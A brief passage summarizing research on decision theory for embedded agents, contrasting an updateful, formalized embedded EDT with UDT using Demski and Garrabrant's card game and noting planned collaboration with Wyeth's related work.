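They leave out policy-based versions of EDT and functional decision theory, which they found hard to formalize for a series of choices. A participant in the discussion called the theory "'just' an mathematically rigorous, embedded EDT" and pointed out that, unlike UDT, it is updateful, meaning that the agent chooses using everything it has observed so far. In Demski and Garrabrant's card game, the agent would therefore show a low card after drawing one, even if it would have preferred beforehand to commit to hiding every card.

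Wyeth had independently studied a similar agent in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. According to the discussion in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the two groups then planned to work together on the questions both theories raise.
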